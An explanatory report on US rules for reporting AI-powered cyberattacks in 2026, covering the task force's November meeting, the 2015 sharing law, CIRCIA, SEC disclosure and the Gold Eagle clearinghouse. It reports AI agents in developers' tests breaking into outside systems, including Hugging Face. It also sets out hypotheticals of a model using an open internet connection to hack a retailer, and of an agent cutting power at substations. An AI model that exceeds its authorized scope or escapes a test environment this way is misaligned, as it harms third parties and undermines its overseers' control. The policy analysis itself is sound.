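# The November 2026 meeting of Trump's AI task force on reporting AI-powered cyberattacks

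## The meeting in brief, and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 November 2026, members of President Donald Trump's task force on artificial intelligence discussed how the US government could get banks, energy companies and other essential services to report cyberattacks carried out in large part by AI. They also discussed how companies that build AI models should report incidents their own models cause. The task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, is a group of senior officials and advisers that Trump announced in early October. Public information about the meeting comes mostly from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which relies on a statement from an administration spokesperson. When a bank doesn't report a break-in, other banks and power companies remain open to the same method. Officials also had a new reason to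 worry because, over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI companies then disclosed a series of other break-ins, often weeks or months later and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### Who reports what

The meeting dealt with two kinds of reports that press accounts often merge. Operators, the companies and public bodies that run essential services, report attacks on themselves. Developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build AI models, report attacks their own models carried out on others.

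Suppose the security staff of a mid-sized bank in Ohio notice on a Monday morning that somebody copied customer files over the weekend. In the logs, they see that an intruder tried one way in after another, all night, with seconds between attempts, and they suspect an AI agent. After they close the security gap, the bank has to decide whether to tell the authorities, and how much to tell them.

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack, on a network that should have no internet connection, but an engineer has left one open. The model finds it, treats a furniture retailer's server as part of the exercise and breaks in. Three weeks later, another engineer reads the logs and works out what happened, but the retailer has not noticed the break-in.

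The bank, as the victim, has only the traces on its own machines and must guess at the rest of what the attacker did. The developer may have a command-by-command record of everything the model did, but its report comes close to a confession. A promise of leniency therefore means something different for each company. It would spare the bank further harm after the attack, but it would forgive the developer, whose product did the damage, and the retailer might reasonably object to that.

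A single event can also lead to both reports. If the retailer were an electricity company, it might report an unknown intruder in March, and the developer might report a stray model in April. Nobody would know that the two reports described the same event until an official matched them.

In November the arrangements for operators were much more developed than those for developers. Two federal statutes already applied to operators, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) and a 2022 law on reporting serious incidents. For developers, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, was still working on national standards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the system Michael planned to build as a source of early warnings about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that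 get a model to ignore its safety rules).

Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, distinguishes the two ideas in the body, but the headline on the page refers to "the hacks that AI agents carry out themselves". A reader could conclude that the government wants banks to report on runaway models, when a bank's attacker may just as well be a criminal using AI.

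### What makes an attack AI-powered

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line (a window for controlling a computer with typed commands). Given a goal, the model writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This continues until the model judges the goal reached or somebody stops it. The same process can help a programmer find a fault in a payroll system or an intruder find a way into one. In a one-page summary of a June executive order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that AI can find unknown weaknesses, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input".

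An AI-powered cyberattack is a break-in in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person ordered it. The word "substantial" is imprecise. The definition excludes a thief who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email and includes one who leaves an agent to attack two hundred companies unattended, but plenty of real cases will lie somewhere between. Victims will also find it hard to judge how much of the work an AI did, because the speed and persistence that suggest an agent have been common in ordinary attack software for decades. If officials ask operators specifically for reports of AI-powered attacks, some reports will be guesses, which is a reason to ask for reports of all serious attacks and sort them afterwards.

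An unauthorized agent attack is an AI-powered cyberattack that no person instructed the agent to carry out. "Unauthorized" means not authorized by the people who run the agent. If a criminal sends an agent into a hospital's network, the attack is AI-powered and illegal, but it is not an unauthorized agent attack, because the criminal ordered it. The furniture retailer's case is an unauthorized agent attack because, although the developer told the model to hack, nobody told it to hack the retailer. The Hugging Face attack is another example.

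Critical infrastructure means the sectors whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. Reuters names banking, energy and emergency services, and the federal government's list also includes water, health care and communications. Private companies own much of it, so the government may learn of an attack on a bank or a power plant only if the owner reports it.

### Weaknesses, incidents and two ways of passing them on

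A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a fault in a program, a password that was never changed, or a forgotten server. An incident is something that has already happened, such as a theft of files or a shutdown. Most vulnerabilities never lead to an incident, and an incident can happen without one, as when an employee is tricked into reading out a password over the telephone.

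The difference affects what a company risks by reporting. A company that reports a fault in widely used software looks diligent, and its main worry is that the fault will become public before the software's maker has a fix ready. Reporting an incident, however, means admitting that the company failed to prevent harm to itself and perhaps to its customers.

Incident reporting means telling an authority that a particular attack or failure has happened. Information sharing means passing on technical details of threats and weaknesses so that others can defend themselves. If the Ohio bank tells its regulator that an intruder took customer files on Saturday night, it is reporting an incident. If it sends other banks the internet address the intruder used and the name of the faulty program, it is sharing information, and it can do so without mentioning the theft. The White House set up a group for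 information sharing in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on vulnerabilities through the group.

Officials do not always keep to this distinction. On 7 December the White House told agencies to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", as quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). The instruction also covers incidents, including ones that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). A politician's promise of better information sharing may or may not cover disclosing that an attack happened.

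### What a company risks by coming forward

The task force discussed how operators could come forward "without fear of legal consequences", as Reuters put it. That phrase covers penalties from regulators, private lawsuits and criminal charges, and different people control each.

A banking regulator that learns of a break-in can inspect the bank and, if it finds that the bank ignored security rules, fine it or order expensive changes. The regulator can also hold back, because it chooses which cases to pursue. Regulatory flexibility means that it does not penalize, or penalizes less, a company that reports in good faith. The task force recommended at least 12 months of this flexibility, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

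Customers whose data the intruder took, business partners and shareholders may bring private lawsuits arguing that the company's carelessness harmed them. Courts decide these cases, often under state law, and a federal agency's leniency does not bind the courts. Congress can limit such suits by statute, as it did for some kinds of sharing in 2015, but an agency generally cannot do so on its own. Stan explains "safe harbor" as a promise that information a company volunteers in good faith will not become legal or regulatory exposure. A regulator's leniency is not enough to fulfill that promise, because the promise also covers private lawsuits.

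Most victims are unlikely to face criminal charges, since being hacked is not a crime, but hiding a breach can lead to prosecution. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal proceeding and concealing a felony, because he had hidden a data breach from the Federal Trade Commission. Developers' liability is less clear, because hacking laws mostly apply to people who intend to break in, and when an AI agent acts without instructions, it is hard to say who intended the break-in.

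Even a company with little to fear from a court may prefer not to report an attack. On that Monday morning, nobody at the Ohio bank knows how much the intruder took, so whatever the staff write to a regulator in the first days will probably be wrong in some detail, and a customer's lawyer may later read it to a jury. An inspector who comes about the stolen files may notice unrelated failings. Customers may move their money if the news gets out. Staff who should be removing the intruder have to fill in forms instead, sometimes several for different agencies, and the task force itself asked for clearer and less duplicative requirements. The report mostly benefits other banks, some of them competitors. If the intruder also keeps quiet, the bank may suffer no harm from staying silent.

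A developer has most of the same reasons to stay quiet, and often nobody else knows about the attack. If the retailer never noticed the break-in, it cannot complain. Legal protection would remove some of these motives, but not the fear of embarrassment or lost customers.

### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

- 18 December 2015: The 2015 sharing law takes effect. People often shorten its name to CISA, which is also the name of an agency.
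- 15 March 2022: The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) becomes law. It requires operators to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency.
- 2 June 2026: Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI and security.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. In the same month the White House announces the coordination group for AI developers and essential services.
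- 29 September 2026: The White House presents a second executive order and the Accord, a nonbinding agreement with leading AI companies, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
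- 15 October 2026: The task force holds its first official meeting and adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. In the same week its leaders warn AI companies against "delayed notification", as Stan reported.
- 2 November 2026: Business groups press Congress to renew the 2015 sharing law for ten years, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.
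- 12 November 2026: Members of the task force discuss reporting by operators and by developers.
- 2 December 2026: House Democrats signal that they will investigate AI companies over hacks that models carried out during testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.
- 7 December 2026: A White House memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and ease the liability that can follow from them.
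- 11 December 2026: The liability protections of the 2015 sharing law run out unless Congress extends them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

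## US rules on sharing and reporting cyberattacks, 2015 to 2026

When the task force met in November 2026, the 2015 sharing law was a month from expiring. The requirements of CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, had still not taken effect because CISA had not issued the rule that would start them.

### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The 2015 sharing law mainly covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat. The statute's list includes suspicious probing of a network, a method of getting past a security control, a vulnerability, and a method of tricking an employee into letting an intruder in. It also includes the harm an incident caused, including a description of the stolen data. The law treats "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks a malicious address, similarly. A measure that damages someone else's computers doesn't qualify, so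 the law doesn't protect hacking back.

These definitions apply whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. If the Ohio bank recorded the commands that an AI agent tried over the weekend, the record would count as an indicator.

The 2015 law lets a private company monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other people's systems with their written consent. Congress included this explicit permission because the Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act restrict who may intercept or disclose private messages, and the traffic on a bank's network, for example, includes messages from customers and staff. Both older statutes have exceptions for companies protecting themselves, but cautious lawyers were unsure how broadly they applied. The 2015 law authorizes the monitoring "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so companies don't have to rely on those exceptions.

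The same phrase introduces the provision that lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. Before sharing, a company must remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows is personal information about a specific individual.

Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company over monitoring or sharing that followed the law. Suppose the bank sends other banks a list of suspicious internet addresses, and one turns out to belong to an innocent customer. The customer cannot sue over the sharing if the bank followed the rules on personal information.

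A company that shares information with the federal government gets this immunity only if it uses the channel that the Department of Homeland Security set up for the purpose or fits one of a few exceptions, such as talking to its own regulator about a threat. A company that emails an FBI agent instead is acting lawfully but cannot count on the same immunity. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, carries out the department's duties under the law and works with the Justice Department to update the instructions for companies, according to CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024).

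Competitors who exchange information also risk an antitrust claim. The 2015 law exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help each other investigate a threat, but price fixing remains illegal.

When a company gives the federal government indicators under the law, federal and state agencies may not use them to regulate that company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They may draw on the indicators when writing general security rules. Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the material through freedom-of-information requests, and the company keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection. Prosecutors may still use the material in cases involving certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

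### What the law leaves exposed

The immunity covers the act of sharing and doesn't change a company's liability for the breach itself. Suppose the Ohio bank sends CISA the intruder's address and the name of the faulty program, and customers later sue because the bank had left the program unrepaired for four months. The sharing law gives the bank no defense, because the suit is about its failure to repair the program.

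The bank's regulator is in a similar position to the customers. It cannot base a case on the shared indicators, but it can still inspect the bank and penalize it for any violations it finds. The word "lawful" weakens the limit further, since a bank that broke a security rule was arguably not acting lawfully.

The 2015 law also doesn't require anyone to share information. This helps explain why the task force was still discussing fear of legal consequences almost eleven years after Congress legislated on it. The law gives much more protection to a company that explains how an attack worked than to one that admits the attack succeeded. A developer could use the law to share the technical record of an attack its own model carried out, but the victim could still sue over the attack.

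### Two lapses and a run of short extensions

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed when the government shut down that night, and a spending law revived it on 12 November. That extension ran out on 30 January 2026, and the law lapsed again for a few days until another spending law extended it to the end of September. On 2 September, Public Law 119-103 extended it to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also reports two lapses, although Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, refers to "a handful".

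Renewal had plenty of support, and the Trump administration repeatedly asked for a multi-year extension. Matishak attributes the short extensions to Republican opposition, mainly from Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul had wanted a renewal to include limits on CISA's dealings with online speech, a separate issue from whether companies should share information about attacks.

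If the law lapses, it still protects companies for what they shared before the expiry date. Anything they share during the lapse loses the immunity, the antitrust exemption and the shield against information requests. Companies often share through automated feeds under standing agreements, and a bank's lawyers will hesitate to approve a three-year agreement under a law with ten weeks left. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, calling short-term renewals "counterproductive". It is harder to establish how much sharing fell during the two lapses.

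By November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators had told Congress that AI threats made a ten-year renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law "urgent", according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. On 8 December the House instead introduced a spending bill with another short extension.

### CIRCIA and the duty to report

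SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, which showed how much the government depended on victims coming forward. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid code in updates to the company's network software and got into several federal departments. The government learned of it after a private security firm found the intruders in its own network. In May 2021, Colonial shut a pipeline that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel after criminals locked its files and demanded a ransom.

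Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, an organization in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it was too large to count as a small business. Some smaller organizations would also have to report, including certain hospitals, communications providers and defense contractors (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* puts the estimated total at 316,244 entities.

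These organizations would report "substantial" incidents, which the proposal defined as those causing a serious loss of data or of the use of a system, a serious effect on the safety of operations, or a disruption of the business. The definition also covered break-ins through a supplier, such as a cloud company. As with the 2015 law, it doesn't matter whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, so an unauthorized attack by an agent would count if the damage were serious enough.

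The company would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has occurred. If the Ohio bank's staff see odd traffic on Monday morning and confirm at noon on Tuesday that somebody copied the files, the report would probably be due at noon on Friday. A company that pays a ransom would have to report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to count as substantial. Companies would also have to update their reports when they learned something important, and the proposal would make them keep logs and other evidence for two years.

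In exchange, CIRCIA protects the report more thoroughly than the 2015 law protects an indicator. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and opposing lawyers may not demand it or any document that the company wrote solely to prepare it. A regulator may not base an enforcement action on information that it got only from the report, unless it lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by filing with CISA. Nobody can sue a company for filing a report. A customer's lawyer therefore could not read the bank's first report to a jury, even if it contained mistakes. These protections also cover voluntary reports.

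The customer's lawyer could still demand the bank's logs and question its staff. The protection "doesn't cover the underlying incident", Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks told Poireault. It also doesn't cover a company that waits for a subpoena. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can request information and then issue a subpoena, and it may pass what it gets to regulators or prosecutors. A company that ignores the subpoena faces a court case, and a federal contractor could lose government work. So once the duty took effect, a company with something to hide would usually be safer reporting on time than not reporting.

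### Why the rule was late

CIRCIA gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and then a target of May 2026, after which the government set a new target of September.

Companies objected mainly to the proposal's breadth, including the number of organizations it covered, the amount of information it demanded and its overlap with other rules. The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reports that officials said they would adjust the process after an industry backlash. In February 2026 CISA invited further comments and scheduled public meetings for March and April. It postponed the meetings after the Department of Homeland Security ran out of funding, and held them online over four days in June.

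CISA sent a final version to the White House budget office on 1 October. The text was not public, so companies could not tell how far CISA had narrowed its proposal, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November, two days before the task force's meeting, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

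There is no sign that CISA issued the rule in the following weeks. Even if it had, a major federal rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so the reporting duties would almost certainly not have begun before January 2027. When the task force discussed how to encourage operators to report, the government's broadest mandatory reporting scheme was still under White House review.

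### The SEC's rule and the complaint about duplicate reports

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required publicly traded companies in every industry to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies may not unreasonably delay that decision. They must file a public notice, Form 8-K, describing the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. They can leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and the attorney general can delay publication if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

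A CIRCIA report would go to CISA in confidence, but anyone, including the attacker, can read a Form 8-K. In November 2023, shortly before the duty to disclose attacks on Form 8-K began, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the gang's break-in. In 2026 a coalition of financial companies appealed to the SEC over incident reporting, according to Weldon's *Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

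The wider complaint is that one incident triggers several reports, each with its own deadline and definition. In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, of which 48 required private companies to report incidents. Those 48 regulations came from 27 agencies, and 15 of the regulations applied to financial services. The Ohio bank, for example, must tell its federal banking regulator about a serious disruption within 36 hours. It may also have to file a Form 8-K with the SEC if its shares trade publicly, and it would have to report to CISA under CIRCIA.

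GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative", and the qualification is fair because no single company faces all 48. A bank, for example, does not have to follow a rule for railways. Still, people in industry told GAO that paperwork takes time away from stopping the attack. In July 2026 GAO questioned a panel of six industry representatives for three hours, and those from every sector named rules that they thought duplicated or contradicted each other. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* warns against reading too much into the panel's findings, since most of those on energy came from one or two people.

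CIRCIA could worsen the problem by adding another report, or ease it by replacing some. The statute lets a company skip the report to CISA if it already gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. The rule's text had not been published, so outsiders could not check his claim. Cairncross's office, which leads the effort to align the rules, had not answered GAO's questions by June.

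The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on Regulatory Harmonization* sets out choices for Congress: write a single reporting framework into statute, give the national cyber director power to overrule other agencies, or wait to see how the pending rules turn out. A single form would help, but it could not replace every other report, because grid officials need to know within the hour that someone is switching off substations, and investors need to know how much an attack will cost.

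### An example: an AI agent attacks an electricity company

At two in the morning on Tuesday 17 November 2026, an AI agent gets into a control center of an electricity company whose shares trade in New York. It opens circuit breakers at two high-voltage substations, cutting power to 60,000 homes until five. By three o'clock the engineers are sure an intruder caused the failure, and they suspect an AI agent because the commands came so quickly and changed each time one failed. Nobody demands a ransom. On Thursday afternoon the company's managers decide the incident is material to investors.

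| Who receives the report | Rule | Deadline in this case | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Form OE-417 | Within one hour, before dawn on Tuesday; a fuller report within 72 hours, by early Friday | Yes |
| The electricity industry's information-sharing center (E-ISAC) and CISA | Grid standard CIP-008-6 | One hour after the company determines that the incident is reportable, so about 4 a.m. on Tuesday | Yes |
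| Investors, through the SEC | Form 8-K | Four business days after Thursday's decision, so Wednesday 25 November | Yes |
| CISA | CIRCIA, substantial incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief, so about 3 a.m. on Friday | No |
| CISA | CIRCIA, ransom payment | 24 hours after payment; none here | No |

Other duties depend on the company's business. If it also ran a major gas pipeline, it would have to report attacks on the pipeline under the Transportation Security Administration's directives. If it ran a nuclear plant, it would have to follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reporting rules. A defense contractor may have to report to the Pentagon within 72 hours. State utility regulators have their own requirements, and state data breach laws would apply if the agent copied customers' records.

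Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA in November 2026, but the grid standard requires companies to report to CISA as well as to E-ISAC. The standard applies to systems that matter to the high-voltage grid, so an attack on a neighborhood substation might never reach the threshold. Companies must report attempts too, but according to Ampyx Cyber, they filed only sixteen reports in the standard's first four years, and none described an incident serious enough to count as "reportable." Ampyx Cyber adds that companies can already file this report on the Department of Energy's form, so the night shift in our example could meet the first two deadlines with one document.

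None of these rules specifically requires the company to say whether AI was involved. The grid standard requires it to report the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the intruder got. The Department of Energy's form has room for a written account, where the engineers could mention their suspicion that AI was used. The SEC's rule is about the incident's effect on the business, and a company could comply without discussing the attacker.

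CISA revised its incident form on 9 November, three days before the task force met. The new version has questions on whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also has questions on the attacker's behavior, which draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. Mascellino's account of the form mentions no question about AI.

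The ATT&CK catalog has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but it describes preparations that a victim rarely sees. The engineers saw only a fast and persistent intruder, and they would probably tick "hacking". CISA says better data will help it connect incidents that look separate, which could reveal that the same agent had tried three other power companies that night. But to count AI-powered attacks, officials would have to search the written accounts for companies' guesses about whether AI was involved.

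## Voluntary testing and a new coordination group, June and July 2026

In April 2026, while CISA was still revising the CIRCIA rule, Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that could find vulnerabilities in computer networks quickly and largely on its own. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day and described the model's abilities as a "step function change", a sudden jump. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reported that threats to the systems that carry payments between banks had already helped trigger his concern about AI.

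A flaw can go unnoticed in widely used software for years because nobody has time to read all the code. An AI model that reads code cheaply can find many of these flaws, which helps whichever side runs it first, attackers or defenders.

Officials disagreed about how quickly to respond. Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On 21 May, Trump postponed an executive order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, CyberScoop reported in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR.

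### Which agency got which task

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. The tasks and deadlines below come from its text.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body | Give priority to defending intelligence and military networks | 2 July |
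| Defense Department (the order uses the name Department of War) | Give priority to defending its own systems | 2 July |
| CISA | Issue binding directives on civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states and operators get security tools | 2 July |
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators | 2 July |
| White House budget office | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | 2 July |
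| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for access to models before release | 1 August |
| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

CISA was to help operators including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and in some cases could help them get access to the most capable models. Its means were limited because, as Horizon pointed out, by June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

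### How the voluntary testing works

A developer with a powerful new model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides after consulting CISA and White House officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark, a set of standard tasks that measures how well a model can hack. If the model scores above a classified threshold, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

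The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic already ran such a program for Mythos, Project Glasswing, and was extending it to about 150 more organizations, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Press accounts usually describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

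Developers can decline any part of the process. The order sets no penalty for skipping the test and no procedure for handling a model that performs alarmingly well on it, and its testing section states that it does not authorize a licensing scheme. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as largely an expansion of existing practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models.

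The last three of those companies signed agreements on 5 May under which they may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions because they learn little from a model's refusal to hack about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. The order moved the central role from Commerce to the NSA, although OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations.

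The government also had ways to pressure developers outside the voluntary scheme. Later in June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should volunteer.

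Officials finished the framework by the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported, but did not publish it. On 4 August they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from what unnamed attendees remember.

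According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but it defines neither condition. Officials from several agencies would review a model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observed that the framework therefore leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

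Critics disliked the secrecy for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, saw an emerging "de facto licensing regime." People outside the process can't tell which of them is closer to the truth without seeing the text.

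Nolan reported that officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then a developer has done much of its own testing, and AI agents broke into other companies' systems during developers' tests that summer. A government review in the last weeks before release would come too late to catch similar break-ins.

### Gold Eagle, the coordination group

The White House announced Treasury's clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of vulnerabilities, sorts them and passes them to people who can fix the software. Treasury leads it, with support from CISA and the Defense Department. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities, but gave no figures.

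The government has not published a list of members. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) infers three kinds of participants from the order: companies that use AI models to look for flaws, software companies that write the fixes, and operators that install them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said developers of open-source AI models were included but did not name any, according to Claims Journal. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Anthropic had said it would take part.

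In a fact sheet of 14 August, CISA describes Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for taking in and checking reports, although the term "coordination group" may suggest meetings between companies.

Treasury was an unusual choice to lead the group. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Bessent had pushed for action, but Treasury had little experience coordinating software repairs. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that Congress had already given this job to CISA and that the government should restaff CISA instead.

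### One vulnerability, from discovery to repair

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model to look for flaws in a free program that reads scanned checks. Volunteers maintain the program, and the Ohio bank's payment software contains a copy of it.

1. The model reads the code and notices that the program trusts the size written at the start of each image file. If the image is bigger than that, the extra data spills into neighboring memory, where an intruder could plant commands. The model builds such a file and crashes the program with it, which confirms the flaw.
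2. The engineer sends Gold Eagle the file, the affected versions and a suggested repair.
3. Gold Eagle checks the report and compares it with others. Two researchers using similar models have found the same flaw, so it combines the three reports.
4. The combined report opens a case in VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. The institute's coordinators contact the volunteers and the payment software company, and judge how urgent the flaw is.
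5. The volunteers correct their program. The payment software company puts the corrected copy into an update for its customers.
6. Gold Eagle alerts operators that the update is urgent. The bank tries it on a spare machine and installs it on Sunday night, when it can interrupt payments.

Steps 3 and 4 follow CISA's August description, as reported by Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. In accounts from July, including one by the law firm Steptoe, reports instead arrive through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle. VINCE is the older and better-tested part. CISA was already using it to coordinate repairs, and people can report through it anonymously.

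The engineer might skip Gold Eagle. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a private coordination scheme, told Cybersecurity Dive that he didn't expect people to go there first with a new flaw. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, and a shortage could leave the report waiting at step 4 for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. But she thought step 3 would be valuable if Gold Eagle did it well, because volunteers who maintain free software have been struggling with the large number of AI-generated reports.

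The last step may be the hardest to speed up. Once the volunteers publish their correction, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI can turn it into a working attack within minutes. If the correction comes out on a Tuesday, the bank is exposed until Sunday. Gold Eagle could tell the bank to hurry, but a specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said that "coordination does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" for the work.

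### The legal risk of reporting a weakness

Reporting the flaw would be riskier for the Ohio bank if it had found the flaw itself, because the report would show when it learned of the problem. Two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submissions could expose banks to regulators or lawsuits.

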